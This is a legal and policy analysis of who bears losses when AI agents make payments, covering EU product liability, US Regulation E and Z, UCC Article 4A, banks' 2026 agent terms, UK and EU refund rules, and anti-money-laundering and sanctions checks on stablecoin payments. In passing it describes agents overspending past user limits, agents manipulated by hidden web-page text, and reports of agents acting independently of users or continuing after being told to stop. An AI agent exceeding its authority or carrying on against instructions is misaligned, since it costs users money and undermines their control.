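The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

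These advantages will rarely help someone whose agent misspent money. The Directive compensates only individuals, so Larkspur could not use it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as the cost of an unwanted loan or an overpriced purchase. The outcome is less clear if an agent erases the only copy of the key to a consumer's crypto wallet. The key is data, and the Directive covers material losses that result from destroying data, so the consumer might be able to claim the value of the tokens.

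American law has a similar gap, because most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed, but that case involved the death of a teenage user, which is the kind of harm product liability was designed for.

### Should the user or the provider pay?

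Under strict liability, users would have to pay for whatever their agents did, even if they had been careful. This would protect people who deal with agents and cannot see their private instructions. Desai and Riedl note that if principals could keep profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent. Kolt quotes another argument for strict liability, a warning that if liability depended on control, operators could escape it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

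The main objection to strict liability is that most users cannot inspect or repair the model behind their agent. A household could owe more than it can afford because of a fault it could not have found. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) questions whether a machine that defies its instructions is still acting for anyone. Strict liability would also reward dishonest sellers who trick agents into bad deals, unless it had an exception, like the one in Article 8, for cases where the other party knew or should have known that something was wrong.

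Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The answer is often the provider, which can test the agent, spot an error that recurs across thousands of customers and correct it for all of them. But the provider does not know what each customer wants. If it had to pay for every bad purchase, customers would have little reason to give clear instructions, and careful customers would pay higher fees to cover careless ones. Providers might also ask for confirmation at every step, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

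"The provider" may also be several companies, since one firm can develop the model, another build the agent and a third offer it to customers. Each could blame the others. Kolt warns that if the law holds specialised agents to a higher standard of care, as it does human experts, large developers might avoid making them, leaving the work to companies with fewer resources and less reliable products.

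The two forms of liability can be combined, because a dispute with a lender is separate from a dispute with a provider. The user could be bound to anyone who dealt with the agent honestly and reasonably, then recover the loss from the provider if the agent broke a limit the provider had agreed to enforce. The provider would cover the interest and fees if Larkspur had set its agent to pay invoices only and the provider's software let the agent borrow anyway, but Larkspur would cover them if it had told the agent to do whatever was necessary to pay suppliers.

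This division makes each side responsible for what it can control, and signed mandates would make the limits easier to prove. It would fail if providers could exclude the duty in their terms, so consumers at least would need a law against such exclusions. For unauthorised payments, consumers already have some statutory protection that a contract cannot remove.

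## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment

In the United States, consumers' protection against payment losses comes mainly from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it. They cover electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, such as transfers, bill payments and debit card purchases. The bank must bear most or all of the loss from an unauthorized payment, but the consumer normally bears the loss from an authorized one, even if the purchase was a bad one. Overspending by an agent is hard to classify because the consumer authorized some spending, but not that much.

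### When a payment is unauthorized

Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*).

A payment does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the access device to the person who made it. An access device is a card, code or other means a consumer can use to start a transfer, and Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) includes a username and password. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

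The commentary applies the exception to relatives and co-workers. If a father lends his son a debit card for $40 of groceries and the son spends $400, the father is liable for the full $400. The bank could not have known about the $40 limit, and the father can at least take the matter up with his son.

Under Regulation E, a consumer whose AI agent makes a wrong payment with her card probably bears the loss. A payment can be unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer made it, and there is an exception for payments by a person to whom she furnished her card. "Person" means a human or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. If a court treats the agent as her tool, she made the payment herself. If it decides that the provider made the payment, the exception applies because she furnished her card to an organisation. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) asks whether an agent that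 buys 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card has stolen the card. On this reading it has not, and the customer must pay for the nuggets.

Regulators and courts have not yet decided how the exception applies to AI agents, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a report for the Swedish business site Realtid. A consumer who gave the agent a restricted payment token has a better argument that the exception does not apply than one who handed over her login. If only the agent can use the token, it may not be an access device, since the regulation defines one as something the consumer may use. In that case the exception would not apply, and a provider whose agent exceeded the token's limit would have acted without actual authority.

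The provider might also have duties under Regulation E, whose definition of a financial institution includes a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if a bank holds the money. A provider that gives customers a card or code for starting payments could therefore have to investigate errors and refund unauthorized payments itself, though most providers would presumably dispute this.

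### How much the consumer can lose

Once a payment counts as unauthorized, the consumer's loss depends mainly on how quickly she reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide for the Federal Reserve's compliance magazine, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen access device:

| When the consumer tells the bank | The most she can lose |
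|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized payment | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier payments, plus everything taken after the 60 days and before her report |

To charge a customer more than $50 for a thief's payments, the bank must show that a prompt report would have prevented the later payments. If the thief did not use an access device, the customer owes nothing for payments in the first 60 days. Her carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

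The rules on notice are also generous to the consumer. She can report by phone, and her notice counts once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never hears about it. Someone else can report for her, so a provider that discovers a break-in could alert the banks on behalf of thousands of customers at once, although each bank may ask for proof that the provider is authorized to act for them.

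Benton describes another rule, under which a bank counts as notified when it learns of circumstances that would lead it to reasonably believe that an unauthorized payment has happened or may happen. If a bank's software flags a strange program inside an account and the bank does nothing, the bank may have trouble blaming the customer for a late report. The rule does not help a customer whose own agent overspent, because that payment probably does not count as unauthorized.

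### Credit cards and business transfers

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and to nothing for charges made after she notifies the issuer. She also owes nothing if a thief used only her card number online. But a charge counts as authorized if the person making it had apparent authority, even without actual authority, so what the shop had reason to believe can matter. The regulation's commentary also makes a cardholder liable when someone she lent the card to spends more than she allowed, until she tells the issuer to stop accepting that person's charges.

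A credit card is still safer than a debit card because the cardholder can dispute a "billing error", which includes goods that never arrived or were not what the shop agreed to supply. She has 60 days from the statement to dispute the charge, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. If the issuer refunds her, it can often recover the money from the shop under the card network's rules. The right to dispute protects her from a dishonest shop no matter who placed the order. It would not have helped Ana with her paper order, because the supplier sent what the agent ordered.

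Regulation Z's limits on unauthorized use cover business credit cards too, though a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to accept more liability. Regulation E does not cover business bank accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs wires and similar transfers from those accounts. Under Article 4A, who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the bank followed the security procedure it had agreed on with the company.

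If that procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment order counts as the company's even if nobody there approved it. The company can shift the loss back to the bank only by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its systems or a source it controlled. Larkspur gave the agent its own login, so the agent's orders will pass the procedure and Larkspur will usually bear the loss.

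Under Article 4A, a company can protect itself with a written agreement or instruction that restricts which orders its bank may accept. The bank can rely on the security procedure only if it also followed those restrictions. If Larkspur's bank agreed in writing to refuse agent orders above $200 and then paid one for $1,200, it could not defend itself by showing that the password was correct. A limit that exists only in the agent's settings does not protect the company in this way.

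### A $200 limit and a $1,200 booking

Suppose Ana tells an agent to book her a hotel room for at most $200. It books a suite for $1,200, she does not stay there, and the hotel refuses a refund. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong and how the agent paid.

If the agent simply made a mistake, Ana probably bears the whole $1,200, including the $1,000 she never agreed to, whether she used a debit or credit card. She gave the agent her card, and neither the bank nor the hotel knew about her limit. The result might differ if a token or signed mandate carried the limit in a form the bank's systems could read, because the bank could then have seen that the payment was too large.

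Now suppose Ana had cancelled the agent's permission on Monday and the agent booked the suite on Tuesday. If she called the bank on Monday, the bank should bear the loss. If she only pressed "disconnect" in the agent's app, the bank had no notice, so Ana has to pay and try to recover the money from the provider. Few customers are likely to know this, because pressing "disconnect" is enough for most apps.

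The rules are clearest for theft. Suppose a criminal steals Ana's bank login from the provider's servers. She learns of the theft on Monday, the criminal takes $200 on Tuesday and $1,000 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She bears $50 of Tuesday's loss. If the bank can show that a report by Wednesday would have stopped Thursday's payment, she also bears $450 of that loss, for a total of $500, and the bank bears the other $700. If she had called on Wednesday, she would have lost only $50. The exception does not apply to the criminal, because Ana gave her login only to the provider.

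The hardest case is a web page with hidden text that manipulates the agent (covered in a later section). If the page makes the agent reveal Ana's card number and a criminal then uses it, this is ordinary theft. If the agent itself makes the payment, the bank will argue that Ana gave the agent access and the agent paid. Ana will argue that the criminal made the payment through her agent, much as if he had taken remote control of her laptop. Her argument is good if the hidden text dictated the payee and the amount, but much weaker if the page merely exaggerated how nice the suite was.

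The table gives the likely result for each cause, with a column for the same payment as a bank transfer from Larkspur's account:

| Cause | Ana's debit card | Ana's credit card | Larkspur's bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overspends by mistake | Ana pays (likely, but untested for software) | Ana pays (likely, but untested for software) | Larkspur pays, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure (settled) |
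| The agent pays after the bank has notice to stop it | The bank pays (very likely) | The issuer pays (very likely) | The bank pays, if it had time to act (likely) |
| A thief uses stolen details | The bank pays all but $50 or $500, if Ana reports in time (settled) | The issuer pays all but $50 at most (settled) | Depends on where the thief got them; untested if from the provider |
| A web page manipulates the agent into paying | Untested | Untested, but Ana can dispute goods that never arrive | Larkspur probably pays |

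The theft case is uncertain for Larkspur because the provider may or may not count as a "source controlled by" its customer. A small business usually has very little control over its software provider, which is a reason to say the provider doesn't count. A reason to say it does is that the business, not the bank, chose the provider.

None of these rules helps someone who pays from a self-custodied wallet, because there is nobody to ask for a refund. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed applying Regulation E to some stablecoin accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May.

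### Agents inside customers' accounts

American banks began to treat this as an urgent problem in October 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios separate from the FCA's Mills Review, that large banks had detected outside AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a login, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

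That last claim needs caution because it comes from unnamed sources, and Mills also reports that many banks generally cannot tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions. An odd transfer may come from a faulty agent, a hijacked one or a customer with unusual wishes. The article does not give the number of accounts or any losses. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named in the article, denied having seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

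Even so, Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks already allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets software see balances but not move money. Budgeting apps have worked this way for years. Read-only access is a sensible stopgap because it prevents an agent from overspending, though the agent could still leak what it sees.

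### The terms of autumn 2026

Banks also rewrote their contracts. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, had already published a paper on agent payments in January. Colliander reports that JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October to bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. Under the new terms, a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway accepts all the risks and losses, including those from unintended acts. On the same day, Bank of America warned its customers not to give their login details to agents.

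Citi followed in mid-November. Its new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a report for the Korean news site Wikitree. The customer bears the loss even if the agent leaks the login or is hacked. The terms do not apply to Citi's own agents. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

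Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, are the most detailed. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them at length. The bank treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", and customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK". It does not "monitor, screen, or review" what agents do, even if someone has manipulated an agent. The definition of an agent is broad enough to cover a simple bookkeeping script. The bank may require customers to register their agents.

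Wells Fargo's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), uses milder wording: requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". A customer who read only the summary could reasonably think the bank would decide each case individually.

Under the most unusual term, customers must cancel an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so, and produce it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until the bank has notice of the cancellation. According to Colliander, a spokesperson said customers can grant and cancel permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see it happen. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that the agent carried on by itself after the customer told it to stop.

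The banks have a reasonable case. Under Regulation E they already pay for most thefts from consumer accounts, and a customer who shares a login with an unknown program makes theft more likely. Banks cannot vet every agent or read the instructions a customer typed into it. But they also have a commercial interest in keeping outside agents away. They are building their own agents, and an outside agent that moves savings to whichever bank pays the best rate would make deposits more expensive for every bank.

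### What a contract can change

A bank's agreement with a consumer cannot raise her liability for unauthorized payments above the limits in Regulation E or waive her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Both Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms acknowledge this. Wells Fargo's, for example, apply "subject to applicable law or regulation". Each term therefore has to be compared with the regulation, and the results differ widely.

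Courts seem likely to extend the existing rule for relatives and co-workers to software. If they do, a contract term that makes the customer responsible for her own agent's mistakes is lawful but adds little to that rule. Wells Fargo's May agreement already treated transactions by people a customer appoints to use her account as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

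Courts are least likely to enforce Citi's term on hacked agents. Labeling a thief's payment the customer's own act doesn't change its legal status, and Ana's case above clearly meets the definition of an unauthorized payment. The term could still be valid when hackers manipulate an agent into paying, because the law on that is unsettled. If a hacker steals a consumer's login and uses it directly, the limits of $50 and $500 should apply whatever she agreed to.

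Wells Fargo's demand for evidence is at most partly enforceable. Under Regulation E, the exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank, and she does not have to prove that she also changed a setting in the agent's app. If the dispute goes to court, the Act requires the bank to show that the payment was authorized. Wells Fargo can ask for the evidence, and a customer would be wise to keep it, but the bank should not refuse a refund because she lacks it. This also answers Duffus's question for consumer accounts. If the customer told the bank as well as the agent, the bank bears the loss from any payment the agent made afterward.

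A similar conflict arises over when a customer's notice takes effect. Under Wells Fargo's May agreement, a delegate's transactions stay authorized until the bank has had a "reasonable opportunity to act" on the notice, unless the law provides otherwise. Under Regulation E, notice takes effect once the consumer has taken reasonable steps to give it. For an agent that pays every few seconds, even an hour's difference could be expensive.

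Business customers have far less protection. Faisal quotes Wells Fargo as saying that its consumer liability rules "do not apply to business accounts". Article 4A stops banks from using contracts to avoid its main rules on unauthorized orders, but those rules favour a bank that followed its procedure. The new terms will probably matter most to small companies like Larkspur, which are the most likely to give an agent the company login and the least likely to negotiate.

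Banks' terms often apply only as far as the law allows. That qualification keeps the terms from being void, but a customer can't learn from it what she is entitled to. If she reads that she is responsible for a hacked agent, she may never ask for her money back. The CFPB warned in June 2024 that terms a company cannot enforce may deceive consumers even when qualified in this way, though it withdrew that guidance in 2025. Regulators are now reportedly examining whether banks' terms on agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 7 December 2026). Financial services lawyers also expect lawsuits (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

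Organised consumer pressure has been modest. Civic Shout's online petition *Tell Big Banks* asks five large banks to require a customer's explicit approval before an agent moves money, to let customers cancel access immediately and to set clear procedures for resolving losses. Approval for every transfer would have saved Ana $1,000, but she would also have to pick up her phone each time the agent paid a $12 bill. Requiring approval only above a limit that the customer registers with her bank would achieve most of the benefit. The bank would also then know her limit, which it currently does not.

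### Promises to cover an agent's mistakes

Some payment companies have accepted part of the risk. American Express has announced a guarantee for agent purchases, and Ant International promises to cover certain agent errors under its Account for Agent. These promises fill the largest gap in the American rules, which is mistakes by an agent that had permission to pay. They are enforceable because Regulation E holds a bank to any agreement that gives the consumer better terms than the law requires.

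Card companies' older "zero liability" promises do not fill this gap. Wells Fargo promises not to hold customers responsible for unauthorized debit and credit card transactions that they report promptly. This saves a theft victim the $50 she might otherwise owe, but an overspending agent's purchase is probably authorized, so the promise would not cover it.

The value of a guarantee for agent errors depends on what counts as an error. It is much easier to prove that an agent broke a price limit than that it bought something unsuitable. Companies that can see the mandate can better offer such guarantees than Ana's bank, which sees only a card number and an amount.

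### Refunds in Britain

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or login. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she deliberately or with gross negligence broke the rules on keeping her security details safe.

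This creates a different risk from the American one, where a consumer's carelessness does not count against her but lending out her card does. In Britain, Ana could argue that she consented to £200, not £1,200. Her bank could reply that she deliberately gave an agent her login, against the bank's terms. She would be safer with a provider that connects through open banking and is licensed to start payments, because her bank would have to refund an unauthorised payment first and then recover the money from the provider.

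Britain also protects victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into making a payment themselves. American banks have no general duty to refund such payments. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse victims who sent money through Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to keep criminals from opening accounts. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim from a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

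These rules apply only if a criminal deceived the customer. If a fake shop's page fools Ana's agent while she is asleep, a bank could reject her claim because nobody deceived Ana herself. That would be an odd result, since she used the agent to avoid reading the page, and the criminal is equally dishonest whichever of them reads it. The rules don't cover the agent's own mistakes or a dispute with a genuine hotel. But if Ana paid the hotel by credit card, British law would make the card issuer jointly liable for a breach of contract on purchases between £100 and £30,000.

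### Strong customer authentication in the EU

EU law has similar refund rules, with a €50 limit instead of £35. It also requires strong customer authentication to prevent wrong payments, a rule Britain inherited. For most electronic payments, the customer must prove who she is in two of three ways, using something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone) or something that is part of her (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the approval must also be linked to the exact amount and payee. If the customer's bank should have required this check but did not, she pays nothing for an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

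Ana would probably have spotted the €1,200 suite on her phone before approving it. But this check works only if a human approves each payment. An agent that had Ana's password and controlled her phone could pass it alone, and the bank's records would show a properly authenticated payment. Under EU law, such a record does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, but she would struggle to explain what went wrong.

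Some payments are exempt, including many below €30 and payments that a shop collects later under an agreement the customer authenticated at the start. Payments made under an agent's standing permission could fit the second exemption if the shop collects the money, but not if the agent starts a bank transfer itself.

When a shop collects a payment, EU and British law also let the customer reclaim an authorised payment within eight weeks if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This right exists for unexpectedly high hotel and car rental bills, but it suits agents unusually well. A €1,200 charge under a €200 permission looks like a strong case for a refund. The shop's bank would reply that the agent specified the exact amount when it confirmed the order, and a court would have to decide whether the agent's confirmation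 counts as Ana's.

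## Money-laundering and sanctions checks on agent payments

A payment that a customer authorised and would never dispute can still be illegal if the money came from a crime or the recipient is under sanctions. Anti-money-laundering (AML) and sanctions rules require a bank to keep checking an account after identifying the customer, in order to catch such payments.

### What a bank does after it opens an account

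The bank starts with the pattern of payments it expects from Larkspur Prints. It asks what the business does and roughly how much money will pass through the account. It also knows that other print shops usually take card payments during the day, pay a few dozen suppliers and run a regular payroll. Software compares Larkspur's payments with this pattern and with general warning signs, such as money that leaves as soon as it arrives.

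Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular people, companies or governments. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes the main American list. Banks check names against it before sending a payment, but often look for laundering afterwards. The ban also covers unlisted companies that are 50% or more owned by listed parties, so banks can't rely on matching names alone.

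When the software flags a payment, an investigator looks through the account's history and may ask the customer for an explanation. If the payment still looks suspicious, an American bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, and it must not tell the customer about the report.

US rules set minimum amounts for some of these duties. The cutoff for reporting cash deposits and withdrawals is $10,000 (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). For suspicious activity, the minimum is $5,000 at banks and, according to American Banker's *FinCEN tightens rules for transactions near the southern border*, $2,000 at businesses such as cheque cashers and money senders. The travel rule, which requires financial firms to pass the sender's and recipient's details along with a transfer, starts at $3,000 in the United States (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN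 and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*).

| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Report large cash transactions | Above $10,000 | Above €10,000 at banks, from July 2027 |
| Report suspicion | From $5,000 at banks, $2,000 at many other money businesses | Any amount |
| Pass on sender and recipient details | From $3,000 | Any amount for crypto sent through a regulated firm; for bank transfers, basic details always and full details above €1,000 if the money leaves the EU |

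The cash rule hardly affects agents because they cannot carry banknotes. The other two matter more because agents' payments can be tiny. At the x402 average of 32 cents, an agent would need more than 15,000 payments to reach $5,000. Banks must add up connected payments when checking for suspicious activity, but the US travel rule generally applies to each transfer separately, so it would not cover payments of this size. The travel rule also exempts most card payments.

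US policy is moving towards fewer reports. On 9 November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a 2020 plan to lower the record-keeping threshold to $250 for transfers into or out of the US, and FinCEN dropped a matching change to the travel rule. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may raise the thresholds for cash and suspicious activity reports and consider how long a bank has known the customer.

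Supporters of higher thresholds point to the volume of paperwork. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026) summarises a letter from two Republican lawmakers, who count about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicion reports in 2025. They also cite a finding that law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of cash reports. This is a fair reason to require fewer cash reports, but it provides little evidence about suspicion reports. Relaxing the rules for long-standing customers is also riskier once they use agents. A bank knows a customer of ten years well, but if that customer connected an agent last week, the bank has almost no experience of how the account will now be used.

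### Why ordinary agent payments can look suspicious

A customer might tell her assistant to check her balance every day and move anything above $2,000 into savings. Gorelov uses this example in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* to explain how harmless automatic transfers can confuse systems built around human habits. KPMG warns that agents can break one task into thousands of small steps at all hours. Its warning signs include bursts of tiny payments around the clock, many transfers just below a threshold, and agents that pay one another in circles with no clear business purpose.

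Honest agents will do some of these things too. Larkspur's agent might split a paper order between six suppliers because each is cheapest for one size. Splitting payments to avoid US reporting or record-keeping rules is a crime called structuring. The bank sees six payments either way, and only the reason for the split differs.

Suspicious payments are also harder to detect when many customers use the same AI model. If 5,000 of a bank's customers have the same shopping agent, many may switch to a supplier that has just become cheaper on the same morning. The supplier would suddenly receive money from thousands of strangers, as an account collecting the proceeds of a scam does. The bank could set its software to ignore the shared pattern, but a criminal whose agent uses the same model would then be harder to spot.

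#### How false alarms add up

An example with invented figures shows how this could affect a bank's investigators. Each month, the bank handles 10 million ordinary payments and 1,000 connected with laundering. Its software flags 80% of the laundering payments and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. One investigator can deal with 200 alerts a month. Agents then add 20 million ordinary payments a month, while the number of laundering payments stays the same.

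| | Before agents | Agent payments flagged at 0.1% | Agent payments flagged at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| Correct alerts | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 7.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Investigators needed | 54 | 154 | 554 |

The last column assumes that the software rates agents as more unusual than humans. If the bank kept its original 54 investigators, they could handle about a tenth of the alerts. If they chose alerts at random, they would reach about 78 of the 800 correct ones, even though the software detects laundering as well as before.

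One remedy is to review agents instead of single payments. Suppose 20,000 agents make the 20 million payments, and the bank reviews each agent's payments for the month as one case. Even if it wrongly flagged 5% of the agents, it would have 1,000 false alarms instead of 100,000. Each case would take longer to investigate, but probably not a hundred times longer. The bank would need to know which agent made each payment, so it has good reason to ask for the credentials described earlier.

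Banks can also use AI to sort the alerts, as the lawmakers encourage in their letter. In the worst case above, a system that correctly dismissed 95% of false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5% of correct alerts would leave 6,260 alerts for humans to review, about 12% of them correct. The bank would then need only 32 investigators. But a sorting system can repeat one mistake thousands of times, so the bank would have to test samples of the alerts it dismissed. The bank would also remain responsible for reporting activity that it has "reason to suspect", even if its software dismissed the alert.

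### A stablecoin payment between self-custodied wallets

All these checks need a firm to carry them out. Now suppose that Larkspur buys $2,000 of stablecoins for its agent to spend on data and designs:

| Step | Regulated firm involved | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur buys tokens from a crypto exchange | The exchange | Customer identity, sanctions and monitoring |
| The exchange sends them to the agent's self-custodied wallet | The exchange, on the sending side only | It can check the wallet's address; an EU exchange must also assess whether Larkspur controls the wallet, because the transfer exceeds €1,000 |
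| The agent pays a designer's self-custodied wallet | None that holds the money | No routine AML checks; the token's issuer may be able to block the transfer |
| The designer's agent pays a third such wallet for computing power | None that holds the money | The same |
| The computing company sells the tokens on an exchange | The exchange | Customer identity, sanctions and monitoring; the exchange can trace the tokens back through earlier addresses |

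In x402, the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain but does not hold the tokens. A later section covers whether it needs a licence.

FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) confirms that AML duties do not apply to the two middle payments or, generally, to companies that only supply wallet software. The public blockchain still records each transfer, but by address rather than name, and criminals can create addresses in bulk. FATF describes how North Korean thieves spread the proceeds of a nearly $1.5 billion theft in February 2025 across more than 125,000 wallets.

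FATF also wants governments to watch whether people start buying goods and services with stablecoins without going through an exchange at either end. Agents could use stablecoins this way. The designer's agent can spend its income immediately, and so can the agent it pays, so the tokens might change hands hundreds of times before anyone sells them for dollars. The exchange where they are sold would know its own customer but might not know who any of the earlier holders were.

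Agent payments are small so far. FATF cites an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis that illicit crypto transactions reached $154 billion in 2025, with stablecoins making up 84%. x402 payments on Base, excluding those that were provably manufactured, came to at most $20.3 million over about nine months. Even if all of them were criminal, they would equal less than 0.02% of the illicit stablecoin total. But FATF acknowledges that data on direct payments between wallets are limited, and x402 is only one way for agents to pay.

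FinCEN (2026) announced on 5 October that it was withdrawing two proposed US rules related to this gap. The first would have required banks and exchanges to keep records, check identities and file reports on certain transactions with self-custodied wallets. The second covered mixers, services that pool crypto from many users to hide where it came from. Because the first rule applied to banks and exchanges, it would not have covered the two middle payments, but it would have given investigators more information about who puts money into self-custodied wallets and who takes it out.

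### What the GENIUS Act requires of stablecoin issuers

A stablecoin's issuer is the only company with some power over every step of a payment. A stablecoin usually runs on a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that carries out transfers automatically. FATF says that issuers can see all transfers of their token on a public blockchain and can program the contract to refuse certain addresses. A frozen address keeps its tokens but cannot send them. The issuer can freeze an address without the owner's key, so a freeze works even on an agent that ignores its principal.

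The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has finalised rules on reserves, redemption and risk management that take effect the same day. These rules leave anti-money-laundering and sanctions requirements to a separate rulemaking, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

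FinCEN and OFAC proposed their own anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules for payment stablecoin issuers on 8 April 2026. The proposal distinguishes the primary market, where the issuer sells tokens to customers or buys them back, from the secondary market, where others trade the tokens and the issuer is involved only through its smart contract (Orrick, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). Larkspur's middle payments are secondary-market transfers.

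In the primary market, an issuer would have much the same duties as a bank, including reporting suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more and applying the travel rule to transfers of $3,000 or more. In the secondary market, it would not have to report a suspicious transfer that involved only its smart contract. In both markets, it would still have to be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transfers, and to obey lawful orders such as seizure warrants.

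This makes the issuer responsible for Larkspur's middle payments under sanctions law but doesn't require it to report any that look suspicious. OFAC reasons that an issuer controls its smart contract, so letting a sanctioned party use the contract counts as dealing with that party. The same reasoning could support a duty to report suspicious transfers, but there is a practical case for treating the two duties differently. A program can instantly check an address against a list, but judging whether a 32-cent payment makes business sense requires knowing the business, and the issuer usually doesn't know who owns either wallet. If issuers had to report every odd pattern, they would probably flood FinCEN with reports about ordinary software.

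Exempting issuers from all reporting still wastes information, because an issuer can see a chain of transfers that no single exchange can. A narrower duty would be more useful, such as reporting wallets that send money to or receive it from an address the issuer has already frozen. FinCEN and OFAC have asked for comments on whether the exemption is appropriate.

The AML rules will probably take effect late, because the proposal sets their start date 12 months after the agencies finalise them. Even rules finalised in December 2026 would not bind issuers until December 2027. American issuers would still have AML duties in the meantime, since regulators have generally treated them as money services businesses. The proposal does not cover foreign issuers, although FinCEN and OFAC have asked whether it should.

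#### The limits of freezing

A freeze works only if the issuer acts while the tokens are still at the address. An agent can pass them on in seconds, but an investigator may need days to identify the wallet and obtain an order. FATF also notes that some stablecoins have no freeze function. It suggests that freezes of the stablecoin USDT at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards in mid-2025 may encourage sanctioned Iranians to use DAI, which issuers cannot freeze.

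A mistaken freeze could be hard to undo. If the designer's wallet received tokens from a thief, the issuer might freeze the designer's honest income as well. A bank customer can call the bank and prove who she is, but the designer may have no relationship with the issuer. An agent whose wallet is frozen may report only that a payment failed. A rule that requires issuers to freeze tokens should therefore also require them to tell people how to appeal.

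### Whose knowledge counts when an agent pays a sanctioned party

Suppose Larkspur's agent buys a $40 design from the cheapest seller it can find, and the seller turns out to be on OFAC's sanctions list. Under the law, Larkspur, an American company, has dealt with a sanctioned party, even though Ana had never heard of the seller.

Larkspur can be liable for a sanctions violation it didn't know about or intend. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a civil penalty for anyone who violates it but reserves criminal penalties for those who do so "willfully". In 2025, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction.

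Liability is strict mainly because sanctions are meant to keep money from the target, and the target can spend Larkspur's $40 regardless of what Ana knew. A rule that punished only people who knew they were paying a target would also reward those who never checked. Software errors are not a defence. In 2019, Apple paid $466,912 to settle a case in which its screening software had failed to match "SIS DOO" with "SIS d.o.o.", the same Slovenian company's name on the sanctions list.

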